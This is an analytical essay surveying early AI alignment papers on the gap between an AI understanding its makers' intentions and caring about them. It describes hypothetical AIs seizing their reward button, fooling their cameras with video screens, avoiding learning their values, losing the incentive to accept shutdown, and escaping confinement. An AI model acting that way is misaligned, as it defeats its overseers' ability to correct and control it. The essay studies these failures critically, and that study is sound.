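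The names people give to parts of a program can also lead them to imagine a ghost in it. The paper cites a 1976 article by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". McDermott warned colleagues against calling a piece of code UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then believing that it understood something or had a goal. He suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood. The same test works on a proposal for a kind AI. If the engineers write a routine that counts smiles and call its output HAPPINESS, they will naturally read the program as one that maximises happiness. Renaming the output G0034 would not change the machine's behaviour, but it would make it much harder to feel sure that the machine will refuse to carry out the surgery.

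A self-improving AI might seem to escape this, since it can read its own code and change it. The paper cites a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the editors of the conference volume, that makes the difficulty precise. His Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the rewriting, but only after it has proved that the change is worth making. Writing $u$ for its present utility function, it adopts new code only when it can prove that

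$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{keep searching for something better})$$

Suppose such a machine counts smiles and proves, beyond any doubt, that its makers meant happiness. This is a true theorem about its makers, but it doesn't establish the inequality, because $u$ contains nothing about what they meant. The machine could rewrite itself from top to bottom and still count smiles at the end. So the power to change its own code adds nothing on the side of kindness that wasn't in $u$ already. (A real AI, which proves nothing and may alter itself by accident, is less tidy.)

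The strongest doubt about the argument concerns machines that learn. A LessWrong user raised it in *Are there really no ghosts in the machine?*, after other readers had cited Yudkowsky's post to rebut the idea that a friendly AI could end up with goals contrary to the ones its programmers gave it. When a system learns from data, its programmers don't write down most of what it ends up doing, so it is misleading to say that it does as they programmed. This is right, and it makes the student anecdotes a poor guide to how such a system will behave. But the numbers adjusted in training are part of the program by the time the system acts, so it still has no self apart from its program. Those numbers may include a motive to do what people mean, if training happened to produce one. Nobody can tell whether they do from the original code or from the argument about ghosts.

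### Hibbard's three objections

The example of the smiling faces already involved a machine that learns. Yudkowsky used Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in the example partly because Hibbard had published his plan in a peer-reviewed journal. The editors of the 2008 volume had asked Yudkowsky to quote particular people who held the views he was attacking. He knew of other researchers who had made similar mistakes, but mostly in conversation or on email lists, and he didn't think people expected an email written in half an hour to meet the standard of a journal paper. Hibbard read a draft of Yudkowsky's essay and sent three objections, which Yudkowsky (2006) answered in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*. The 2011 paper cites the exchange but dates it to 2004.

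Hibbard first objected to the example of the army's neural network, which supposedly learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead of spotting tanks. He had never proposed using a network like that, and he thought Yudkowsky was refuting his idea by describing the failure of another. Yudkowsky replied that the fault was common to supervised learning, in which a machine adjusts itself until it fits a set of labelled examples. Hibbard had not produced an algorithm free of it. He could always appeal to a better implementation, but by that standard, Yudkowsky wrote, "all you need for Friendly AI is a computer program".

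Yudkowsky thought only one AI proposal of the time was exact enough to rule out this escape: Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that maximises its reward. He would have used it in the essay if it hadn't taken so long to explain. It is reasonable to demand an exact design from someone who says his AI is safe, but failing to provide one doesn't prove that the AI is unsafe, and Yudkowsky had no algorithm of his own to offer.

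Hibbard's second, indignant objection in *Magical Categories* was that molecular smiley-faces couldn't fool a superintelligence. Yudkowsky first replies sarcastically, "Oh, so the SI [superintelligence] will know 'That's not what we really mean.'" He never denies that it would know, but says that people judge how stupid an outcome is by how far it is from their own goal. Even a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the army's photographs, would have sorted them by the weather, which looks foolish only to someone who wanted it to detect tanks. He then states the argument about ghosts briefly, saying that nobody gives the AI its code to review and return if it does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code."

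The galaxy-sized network isn't a very good answer to Hibbard, because it is a huge classifier that understands nothing, and he was talking about a superintelligence, which would know a great deal about faces and the people who have them. A better answer is that such an AI could have two concepts of a smile. It would learn the concept people use because it needs to predict people, but it would pursue the concept its reward system scores.

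This also answers a sharper version of the objection, which Richard Loosemore quotes in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. Hibbard says that Yudkowsky's AI has to be clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. The AI could tell them apart and still make the tiny faces, because its reward doesn't depend on its best judgment. Hibbard could avoid this by making the reward system as discriminating as the rest of the AI, which seems to be what he intended. The molecular faces would then earn nothing, but the AI would still be rewarded for real smiles on real people, however it obtained them, so Hibbard would have improved the definition of a smile without making the AI want happiness.

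In his email, Yudkowsky also explains why nobody would catch the mistake in time. A young AI can't make molecular faces, so no one shows it one labeled "not a smile". By the time it can make them, it is a superintelligence, and "your frantic frowns are outweighed by a vast number of tiny molecular smileyfaces". As a rough illustration, suppose each smile counts as one and each frown as minus one. If all of the roughly seven billion people alive in 2011 frowned at once, the total would be minus seven billion. A gram of carbon contains about $5 \times 10^{22}$ atoms, enough for $5 \times 10^{16}$ faces of a million atoms each, which would outweigh those frowns about seven million times over.

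This AI counts the frowns correctly. It knows that people object, and it goes ahead because their objections are a small number in a large sum. Few, if any, other passages in the exchange show the gap between knowing and caring as clearly, although most of this one is about labels that the programmers failed to supply, which is the specification problem.

Hibbard's last objection was that he had already replaced the fixed smile-detector in a 2004 paper. The newer design had two sets of learning processes that run side by side. The recognisers learn to identify humans and tell whether they are happy, based on the agreement of the humans they currently recognise. The behaviour learners work out what to do, and their reward is human happiness as the recognisers currently judge it. Hibbard thought this was safer in a world that intelligent machines would be changing quickly.

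The two proposals differ in whether people can keep correcting the machine, although Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no relevant difference between them. In the 2001 plan the engineers hard-wire the result of the training, after which nobody can tell the machine that a molecular face isn't a smile. In the 2004 plan people continue to supply labels, and they could object to the first molecular face that appeared. That partly repairs the fault Yudkowsky had described a few paragraphs earlier.

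The repair has a flaw, because the recognisers learn from whatever they currently classify as human. If they came to classify some artificial creatures as human, and there were enough of these creatures, their judgments of what happiness is could outweigh ours. The behaviour learners might also drug people until they agreed that they were happy. An AI of this kind could know exactly what its original makers would have said about this, but their opinion would affect its behaviour only while they were able to give it.

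The dispute ended more amicably than it began. Yudkowsky had offered to add a footnote saying that Hibbard no longer considered the old paragraph representative and linking to any response he wrote. Springer later reprinted a shortened version of the 2008 essay as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, in the same collection as Muehlhauser's two chapters. A note there records Hibbard's objection, Yudkowsky's reply and that the 2004 design had superseded the one from 2001. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses equations to define the behaviour of future AI systems and to describe ways they might do unintended harm. Its title page lists two affiliations for him, his university and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

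### Frankena's list

The argument about ghosts is an answer to people who expect an AI to repair a bad goal. To answer those who think they can write down a good goal in a few words, Yudkowsky turned to the American moral philosopher William Frankena. In his textbook *Ethics*, Frankena listed things that people have held to be good in themselves, apart from anything they lead to, including life, consciousness, health, pleasure, happiness, truth, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, a just distribution of goods, power, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation.

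Stated in full, complexity of value is a claim about the shortest possible description of such things. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of information is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

$$K(V) = \min\{\,|p| : \text{program } p \text{ outputs } V\,\}$$

Here $V$ would be a complete ranking of possible futures by how good they are for people, and $|p|$ is the length of the program in bits. A million repetitions of the digit 7 have very low complexity because one line of code can print them. The claim is that no such short program can produce $V$.

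Arbital gives two reasons for believing this. The list has more than one item, and many of the items have no simple definition that separates their valuable forms from their worthless ones. Knowledge is on the list, for example, but hardly anybody thinks it worth a lifetime to learn the number of grains in each bucket of sand on a beach. A definition of "knowledge" would have to exclude that and every other form of knowledge that nobody wants. These reasons make the claim plausible but don't prove it. Arbital adds that nobody can settle the matter without first settling what makes a moral claim true, for instance that people would accept it in reflective equilibrium. The length of the list won't persuade someone who believes that goodness is one simple thing and that Frankena's items are only different ways of obtaining it.

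One of Yudkowsky's readers had made a similar objection in 2009, using Deep Blue, which scored chess positions with a function of some 8,000 parts. The parts were only a means to winning, so anyone who lost all of them could build a good chess computer again from the short instruction to win at chess. The reader suggested that human values might also be a long list of means to a goal that could be stated briefly. Another reader answered by imagining an emotional Deep Blue that took joy in each of the 8,000 parts, whether or not it won. It would regard losing them as a disaster, and it would have no reason to care that its programmers had only wanted a chess champion.

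The reply is a good one, and the machine in it is in our position. People know that sexual desire evolved because it spread their ancestors' genes, and they use contraception anyway. They understand the process that made them and don't adopt its "purpose", which is as near as there is to an everyday example of knowing without caring. (Evolution has no intentions, so nobody is being disobeyed.)

Like Fox in his talk, the LessWrong wiki warns about goals picked at random, which would almost never match $V$ if $V$ is complex. Suppose the shortest description of $V$ is 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. The chance of producing it by tossing coins is about one in $2^{8000}$, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Engineers don't choose an AI's goals at random, but the figure is still a useful measure of how much information has to get into those goals from somewhere.

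Programmers don't have to supply all 8,000 bits themselves. An AI that studies people will collect them while learning to predict what people do, so the complexity of human values is no great obstacle to its *knowing* them, and the difficulty is getting them into its goals. A programmer could try a goal like Tarleton's, which refers to what people value and might be quite short to state even though the values themselves are complex. Yudkowsky recommends more or less this in the Springer abstract when he speaks of learning and inheriting human values in detail. Frankena's list is therefore stronger evidence against giving an AI a simple list of goods than against giving it a simple instruction to find out what people value.

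Frankena's list also bears on how bad a near miss would be. In his blog examples, Yudkowsky removes one whole value and leaves the others perfect. A machine that learned its goals from examples seems more likely to get all of them slightly wrong, which can still be ruinous if it pursues them hard enough. Suppose the real worth of a quantity $x$ is $x - x^2/100$, but the AI has learned to value $x$ itself. At $x = 10$ the real worth is 9 and the AI's score is 10, so its makers would notice very little. The real worth is highest at $x = 50$, falls to zero at 100, and reaches minus 9,000 at 1,000, while the AI's score keeps rising. The size of the disaster depends on the shape of the error and on how far the AI can pursue its goals, neither of which can be determined from the list.

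### The researcher who wants no constraints

Some AI researchers did not want to give a machine human values at all, whether by listing them or by having it learn them. They objected that it would be provincial to build an AI that shares "our values", as if the civilisations of the far future had to consist of squishy creatures with ten fingers. In the longer version of the paper, Yudkowsky has some sympathy with this objection, but he points out that the wish to respect the desires of future beings, and to let them develop as they like, is itself one of the researcher's preferences. Other powerful processes need not share it. Natural selection, for instance, has no preference against old elephants starving to death or gazelles dying in agony. So even someone with cosmopolitan values "cannot take a hands-off approach to the value systems of AGIs", because most random utility functions would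 lead to a sterile and boring future.

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that an AI would not need a taste for novelty to behave as if it disliked repetition, because any efficient agent has to explore before it settles on a plan. If its plan involves spreading through the galaxy, it will be exploring for a very long time. This is a good point about the agent's near future, but the agent explores only while it expects to find a better way of reaching its goal. When the expected improvement is no longer worth the effort, it will stop and repeat the best thing it has found, whereas someone who values novelty for its own sake would carry on. The critic could also have asked why a galaxy of interesting machinery should count as worthless. Yudkowsky's answer, that it would seem pointless *to us*, will satisfy only people who think that our judgment is the one to use.

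Yudkowsky does not plainly state in either of the paper's abstracts that a superintelligence would understand what its programmers meant and ignore it. He comes near to it in the longer version's passage on cosmopolitan values, where he explains that the future goes wrong because the AI "does not share our own intuitions about the importance of things like novelty". He is more direct about motive here than in the stories about students, whose computers had no motives at all. But the sentence would be true whether the AI had studied those intuitions in every detail or had never come across them.

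## 2011: Formal agents whose knowledge and goals are separate

The computers in Yudkowsky's stories understand nothing, so they can't show what a machine would do if it understood people perfectly. For the conference in Mountain View, Dewey formally defined such a machine and worked out what it would choose. He starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's theory that ultraintelligent machines would repeatedly improve themselves. How well human values fared afterwards would depend on the machines' goals, so Dewey compares different ways of giving them goals.

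In all of his designs, the agent acts, receives an observation, and acts again until a last step $m$. A history $h$ is the complete record of these actions and observations, and $e$ is the part that has already happened. The probability $P(h \mid e,a)$ is the chance that the whole history is $h$ if the agent, having seen $e$, now does $a$ and chooses well from then on.

Dewey built on AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which bases its probabilities on every program that could be generating its observations. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) explains that, before seeing any evidence, AIXI gives a program of $|q|$ bits the weight $2^{-|q|}$, so a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. No computer could carry out the full calculation, but that doesn't affect the argument, which needs an agent whose ignorance can't explain its actions.

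### Rewards and written goals

AIXI itself is a reward maximiser. At step $k$ it picks the action

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid e,a)\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward that arrives at step $i$ of the history $h$, and $\arg\max$ means "the action that makes this total largest". Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, have long discussed Richard Sutton's hypothesis that such a sum captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes it as a standard reference point. Dewey thinks the sum captures only the goal of getting rewards. Since people have other goals, he expects an AI of this kind to work at cross-purposes to them often.

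Suppose the makers press a button whenever the machine pleases them, and each press is worth one point. The machine will study what pleases them, because that predicts the presses. If it can expect 100 presses from good behaviour and a million from taking over the button, it will take over the button. Dewey mainly wanted to get this point across at the conference. He told LessWrong readers afterwards that most people had understood it, but that almost nobody seemed convinced the problem was urgent or could be solved. The next year, Muehlhauser and Helm drew on his paper when they set reward maximisers aside in a note to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They also questioned whether such an agent could become superintelligent, since it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware.

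Dewey's next design replaces the rewards with a utility function $U$ that the programmers write in advance:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P(h\mid e,a)\,U(h)$$

This agent has no interest in a button. Dewey pointed out that it would also rarely have a reason to rewrite $U$, much as Gandhi has no reason to take the pill.

Hibbard objected on a mailing list that anyone could call the output of $U$ a "reward" and turn the agent back into a reward maximiser. Dewey correctly replied that rewards, by definition, come from the environment. But another reader pointed out a weakness that this definition doesn't fix. $U$ scores only what the agent does and observes, so an agent whose goal is to see smiles could put a video screen showing smiles in front of its cameras.

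The knowing-versus-caring gap appears here as it did in the expected-utility sum for the smiling AI, because the evidence $e$ enters only through $P$.

Give that AI two options that are both certain to succeed. Act A is the surgery, and act B is telling jokes.

| | Score under the written goal (smiles) | Score under the intended goal (happiness) |
|---|---|---|
| Act A: surgery | 10 | 0 |
| Act B: jokes | 4 | 10 |

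The agent with the written goal compares 10 with 4 and chooses the surgery. If it then reads a signed statement from its makers that they meant happiness, it makes the same comparison. It never uses the right-hand column, although it could fill it in correctly.

It is unclear how much this proves about real machines, because Dewey showed in a draft that *every* agent can take this form. For any agent, let $U$ be 1 if each action in the history is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises $U$ will behave just like the original, even if the original was a machine that grew kinder as it learned. So the formula doesn't rule out such a machine, because its kindness would be part of $U$.

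### An agent that learns its goal

Engineers who can't write the right goal might still be able to write down what would count as evidence for it. Dewey calls an agent built this way a value learner, and claims that it can learn and maximise any utility function that was unknown at the start, provided its makers supply that idea of evidence. Its rule is

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{h}P_1(h\mid e,a)\sum_{U}P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

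$P_1$ makes the predictions, as $P$ did before. $U$ now ranges over a pool of candidate utility functions, and $P_2(U\mid h)$ is the probability that a candidate is the right one, given the history $h$. The agent scores each future under every candidate and weights the scores by these probabilities. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* describes this as a distribution over utility functions with rules for updating it.

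Put both columns of the table into the pool, and let $p$ be the probability of the intended goal. The surgery is then worth $10(1-p)$, and the jokes are worth $4(1-p)+10p$, which is $4+6p$. The agent prefers the jokes when

$$4+6p>10-10p,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>0.375$$

At $p=0.2$ the surgery still scores higher than the jokes, by 8 to 5.2. Now the AI reads its makers' emails, which its rule treats as four times as likely if the intended goal is the right one as if it isn't. The odds on that goal rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so $p$ becomes 0.5 and the jokes score higher, by 7 to 5. The AI therefore switches from the surgery to the jokes, whereas the same emails did not change what the other agent did.

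A value learner also has a reason to ask its makers what they value. At $p=0.3$ it would choose the surgery, for an expected score of 7. If their answer would settle the matter, it could choose the surgery or the jokes accordingly and score 10 either way, so asking raises its expected score by 3 points. An agent with a fixed goal gains from asking only if the answer helps it predict what its makers will do.

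### When the rule for evidence is wrong

All of this depends on $P_2$, which the programmers chose, just as they chose the smile-counter. The inner sum $\sum_U P_2(U\mid h)\,U(h)$ assigns each history a single number, so it is itself a utility function, and it stays the same however much the agent learns. The value learner is therefore a fixed-goal agent whose goal refers to evidence. Improving $P_1$ doesn't change $P_2$, and nothing in the program checks whether $P_2$ is sensible.

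Suppose the programmers write a rule that ignores emails and treats every hour of film of a smiling crowd as doubling the odds on the written goal. The odds on the intended goal start at 1 to 4. After three hours of film they are 1 to 32, which makes $p$ about 0.03, and the surgery wins by 9.7 to 4.2. The machine has also read the emails, and it uses $P_1$ to predict, with 99 per cent confidence, that its makers would say they meant happiness. The two figures are consistent because the 99 per cent is a belief about the makers, while the 3 per cent is the weight that the programmers' rule assigns to the intended goal. The machine knows what its makers want, but that knowledge has almost no influence over what it does.

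A rule can also fail because the intended goal isn't in the pool of candidate goals. Its probability then starts at zero and stays there, because Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Learning from labelled examples also has difficulties, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) still described as open problems.

One hope for value learning has been that such an AI would let people switch it off. In a later framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI is uncertain about its reward function and learns it by interacting with a human expert. It treats an attempt to shut it down as evidence that being off is better. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether this is a strength or a flaw. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes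 the incentive to obey. He would rather rely on one small verified module than on the correctness of an entire prior distribution. That seems safer, since people would most want to stop an AI with a badly wrong rule.

Even a sensible rule can give the agent a motive to avoid learning. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) explains how with an example borrowed from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent is split evenly between valuing cake and valuing death, and it can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It may first ask which is right, and the answer will settle its values.

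Suppose the agent doesn't know what the answer will be and judges the future by its present, divided values. If it asks, it expects to bake one cake half the time and cause three deaths half the time. Its present values give each result half its full value, so asking is worth $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1.5=1$. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Dewey's formula avoids this version of the problem because $P_2(U\mid h)$ depends on the whole history, including the answer, so each future is scored by the goals the agent will have then. Asking is then worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2$.

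In Armstrong's other, worse version, the agent has already worked out from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake" if it asks. Asking is then worth 1, for one cake, while staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask and causes three deaths. It knows the answer to the moral question, but its values stay split evenly between cake and death until somebody says the answer aloud. This is perhaps the neatest formal example of an agent that knows better, and its rule for learning values lets it go on not caring.

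Armstrong's remedy is a law he calls conservation of expected ethics. An agent that can foresee how its values will change should change them now, just as someone who is certain of tomorrow's evidence should already believe what it supports. In symbols,

$$E\big(P(C(u)\mid h,a)\big)=P(C(u)\mid h)$$

for every action $a$, every utility function $u$ and, in this formula, every fact $h$. $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct one, and $E$ is the average over what might happen. The cake agent breaks the law, because asking would move its probability for cake from 0.5 to a foreseeable 1. Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to design an agent that obeys.

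Armstrong returned to the problem with researchers at DeepMind. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. A child who already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" will ask the mother. Formally the child has learned its goal from a parent, but in fact it chose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

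Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable when the right goal depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't alter. If the parents are certain to agree with each other, the child's process is uninfluenceable, and asking either parent only reveals which goal was already right. They also describe a way of making any learning process uninfluenceable. This prevents manipulation, but an agent that can't influence its rule could still have the wrong one, such as a rule that always answers "smiles".

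### Goals in an outdated picture of the world

Dewey's agents score histories of actions and observations. Their goals always apply, because an agent may change its beliefs about physics but not its list of possible camera readings. The drawback is that an agent could score well by pointing its camera at a video screen showing the right images. People who want a goal about the world itself have to state it in terms of what the world contains, and that goal may stop applying if the AI later concludes that the world contains something else.

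de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, wrote about this for the Singularity Institute. An ontology, in his sense, is the model of the environment that an agent uses for predicting and evaluating the results of its actions. He imagines an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. Its makers then replace its model with a quantum one, which may contain no reference to atoms at all. The agent now predicts better than before and can't say which outcome it wants. He considers Hutter's way out, a goal defined entirely by the agent's inputs, and finds it unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want, and the agent may manipulate it.

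His own method translates the goal. Call the old set of possible states $O_0$ and the new set $O_1$. The programmers' utility function $U$ scores only states in $O_0$. de Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that says, for each new state $s$, how probable it is that each old state $t$ corresponds to it. The new utility function is then a weighted average of the old scores:

$$U'(s)=\sum_{t\in O_0}\phi(t\mid s)\,U(t)$$

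To find $\phi$, he also looks for a map in the opposite direction, and chooses the pair that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. One can translate a state from the new model into the old, predict an action's effect there, translate the prediction back, and compare it with the new model's direct prediction. He measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another, and a computer searches for the maps that minimize it. Under these maps, the two models must also agree about what the agent would see.

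In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five places. de Blanc ran his search ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. In that result, the new left and right ends correspond to the old left and right ends, the second place to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle place, which has no obvious counterpart, splits almost evenly between the old second place (0.503) and the old third (0.496). The translated goal gives the new right end a score of 1 and everywhere else 0, so the agent walks to the right end, as most people would expect.

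The split would matter if the goal were less simple. If the programmers had scored the four old places 0, 1, 3 and 10, the new middle place would score about 2, halfway between its two counterparts. That score is a reasonable guess, but the programmers never expressed an opinion about a fifth place.

de Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says that it works only for one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones, and hopes that others will do better. Readers in the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* liked the problem more than the solution. One thought the search for a specific algorithm doomed, or at least highly premature, because so many hard philosophical questions came first. Another asked why he had picked a divergence that isn't symmetrical. The complaint loses some of its force because he adds the divergences up in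 both directions, treating each model in turn as the true one, though he doesn't explain why he prefers this measure to others.

A commenter on LessWrong later raised a bigger objection. If programmers state both an AI's goal and all the hypotheses it can consider in one vocabulary, the AI can never abandon that vocabulary. It will describe the new physics in the old terms or get more and more confused, and either way the goal will still apply. This is true of an AI built that way, but it doesn't apply to a machine that learns its own concepts from data, and a confused AI whose goal still applies is hardly reassuring.

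Colthurst (2013) accepted the problem but doubted that the translated goal would be the one the robot's makers wanted. In his example, a robot believes it lives on a line with positions 0 to 9, and its goal is to get as far along as it can. It then finds that there are really 100 positions, 0 to 99, ten for each old one. Under the obvious translation, every position from 40 to 49 scores 4, so the robot has no reason to go from 40 to 49, and it gets the top score as soon as it reaches 90. Its makers presumably wanted the score to rise steadily. A commenter correctly replied that de Blanc's $\phi$ uses probabilities and so could produce a smooth slope, but de Blanc requires that the labels on the states make no difference, and chooses $\phi$ for how well the two models match, without considering what the makers wanted.

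Colthurst notes that his alternative resembles Dewey's value learner. The robot would start with a preference among possible utility functions, perhaps for smooth or simple ones, and pick the highest-ranked one that agrees on average with its old goal. The designer has to supply that preference too. As a warning, Colthurst points out that evolution gave him workable goals, such as eating sugar and fearing spiders, and a brain that is mostly convinced the universe is a quantum wave function, but no satisfactory way to turn those goals into preferences about wave functions.

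## 2011 to 2012: Versions for ethicists and safety engineers

Readers needed some mathematics to follow Dewey's and de Blanc's accounts of agents, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* for philosophers and used no equations. They drafted the chapter by 2011 for a Cambridge University Press handbook published in 2014. Much of it covers topics other than safety, such as bank software that rejects black applicants although it has no data on race, and whether a machine that could suffer would have moral status, but the part about safety begins with the example of a toaster.

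A toaster is designed to make toast, but that purpose exists only in the designer's mind. Nothing inside the toaster represents it, so a cloth in the slot may catch fire. Designers can make a toaster fairly safe because they can picture almost everything that will happen to it. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee every chess position it would face, so they had to rely on its search for winning positions.

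An AI that can work in any field will meet situations that nobody anticipated, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that any list of safe behaviours could cover them. They would have designers define good behaviour by its results, for example as "X such that the consequence of X is not harmful to humans". This definition wouldn't work for a toaster, which can't foresee the consequences of what it does. If a machine can foresee consequences, people would have to verify what it is trying to do, because they couldn't check its behaviour in every situation.

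More intelligence would improve the machine's forecasts of X's consequences, but someone would still have to put the words "not harmful to humans" into its goals. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter relies on this gap between knowing and caring without stating it. If understanding were enough to make a machine safe, nobody would need to verify what it is trying to do. But their toaster goes wrong because it doesn't know its purpose, so a reader could easily suppose that a machine that did know its purpose would be safe.

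### Archimedes' machine

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also answer the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who held that nobody can control intelligence because clever beings get around any barrier. They reply that an AI able to rewrite itself would still have to want to become hostile, and a peaceful one wouldn't, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. But an AI with stable goals would also keep any mistakes its makers made in setting them.

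Suppose Archimedes of Syracuse had built a long-lasting AI with the fixed moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. If its goals were stable, it could read all the abolitionist literature, predict modern opinion perfectly, and still approve of slavery. Unlike the smiling AI, which failed its makers, this one would do exactly what Archimedes intended, while knowing and ignoring the values of people today.

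Random drift in the machine's values wouldn't help, since the Greeks couldn't have improved their ethics by rolling dice. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how an AI with no more moral expertise than Archimedes could recognise some of our ethics as progress rather than mere change. They don't want a "super" version of Greek ethics, or of ours. As with Deep Blue, the programmers would describe the question and leave the machine to find the answer. But the rules of chess determine who has won, and nobody has comparable rules for moral progress. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that people would first have to understand the structure of ethical questions the way they already understand that of chess.

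### Predicting moral answers

*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Fox, was more critical of ethicists. It appeared in the philosophy journal *Topoi* but proposed a new branch of engineering. Yampolskiy and Fox complain that most papers on machine ethics only argue about which school of human ethics to install, such as Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish ethics.

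In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and two co-authors discussed a "Moral Turing Test", which in Yampolskiy and Fox's account a machine passes by predicting people's answers to moral questions. Yampolskiy and Fox object that such tests "test prediction power, not motivation to act on moral principles". This distinguishes knowing human values from caring about them more plainly than anything in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter. A machine might also pass to avoid being destroyed, the reason given in the 2010 overview.

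If safety depends on motives, engineers can't add it afterwards as a set of rules. A superintelligent AI could probably outwit every constraint, so Yampolskiy and Fox conclude that it "must want to cooperate". They also write that such AIs can bypass rules "if they so choose". The phrase is odd because it implies a will separate from the AI's program, an idea that *Ghosts in the Machine* had rejected. Their point is sound for a rule that obstructs a goal the AI already has, such as a filter on its messages, but the AI would have no reason to get round a rule that was part of its goal.

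Until someone can build an AI with the right motives, people might get some use out of one whose motives they don't know. Yampolskiy's protocol isolates the AI and allows only "safe questions", which have a fixed set of answers that people can check. Suppose a scientist has devised two possible cures for cancer that seem equally promising, each needing three years' work, and asks the AI which to try first. Neither can be a trap set by the AI, because the scientist devised both. If exactly one works, a lie would only delay it by three years. The scientist benefits from the AI's knowledge without relying on its goodwill. Yampolskiy and Fox call confinement a stopgap, since a superintelligence might find ways out that its keepers haven't imagined, perhaps through the tiny electrical currents it runs on.

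Chalmers had asked whether a superintelligence would necessarily have morality as one of its final goals. Yampolskiy and Fox answer that AIXI is as intelligent as possible whichever reward function it has. This is persuasive only if "intelligent" means good at achieving goals in many environments, as they say it does. A philosopher who thinks that real intelligence includes seeing what is right can reject that definition, and the argument with it. (Muehlhauser and Helm stopped using the word "superintelligence" partly because of its human associations.) But a machine that was merely very good at achieving its goals could still do all the damage that Yampolskiy and Fox describe.

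Hanson, Yudkowsky's former co-blogger, argued in 2009 that people needn't care much what robots want, provided both sides accept the same law. He argued that even robots vastly more capable than people might respect our property, because they would use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Yampolskiy and Fox reply that the law cannot constrain a single intelligence far more powerful than the state. That is true, but Hanson was describing many robots that could restrain one another.

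They discuss that case in a later chapter and accept that superintelligences of roughly equal power would have reasons to cooperate. But they think rough equality is unlikely, and expect that an AI which improved itself fast enough would suppress its rivals. Their disagreement with Hanson is mostly about how quickly one AI could pull ahead of the others, and neither position assumes that the machines would care about people.

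Yampolskiy and Fox are blunter than the 2010 overview for newcomers. They write that machines without Friendliness "will come to destroy humanity" as a side effect of pursuing their goals, but they support this only by saying that a superintelligence will "likely" find our resources useful.

### Motives that evolution gave us

People project human motives onto machines both when they fear them and when they trust them. Yampolskiy and Fox's example is Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose manifesto predicted that machines would end up in control. They object that he imagines machines seeking to dominate us, whereas the desire to dominate evolved in humans and other animals because it was useful to them. The general point is good, but Kaczynski is a poor example. In the passage they quote, he denies that the machines would wilfully seize power. He fears that people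 will come to depend on them too much to switch them off, which could happen even if the machines had no desires.

The later chapter, "Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model", appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 Springer collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. Yampolskiy and Fox define a mind as something that optimises, and look for optimisers that are nothing like people. Evolution designs animals, although it has no foresight or consciousness. Markets often serve producers and consumers better than central planners do, although no mind directs them. Humans overvalue things they already own, a bias known as the endowment effect, but trading software can ignore it. People value survival for its own sake because evolution made them that way, but an AI might value it only as a means to something else.

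The examples of evolution and markets show that a powerful process needn't have any human feelings. They don't show that a mind could understand what people want and not care, because neither evolution nor a market understands what people want. The lack of human feelings is as much a reason not to expect malice as not to expect kindness. Yampolskiy and Fox accept this, and think an AI could be more altruistic than any person, since its designers would be building it to serve someone else. Their warning against human analogies therefore isn't enough to show that a hostile outcome is likely. For that they need the separate argument that most goals give an AI a use for our resources.

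They also make an exception for minds that start out human, such as a detailed computer copy of someone's brain. Such a copy would begin with human values, although they worry that it might be corrupted by having more power than any tyrant has had.

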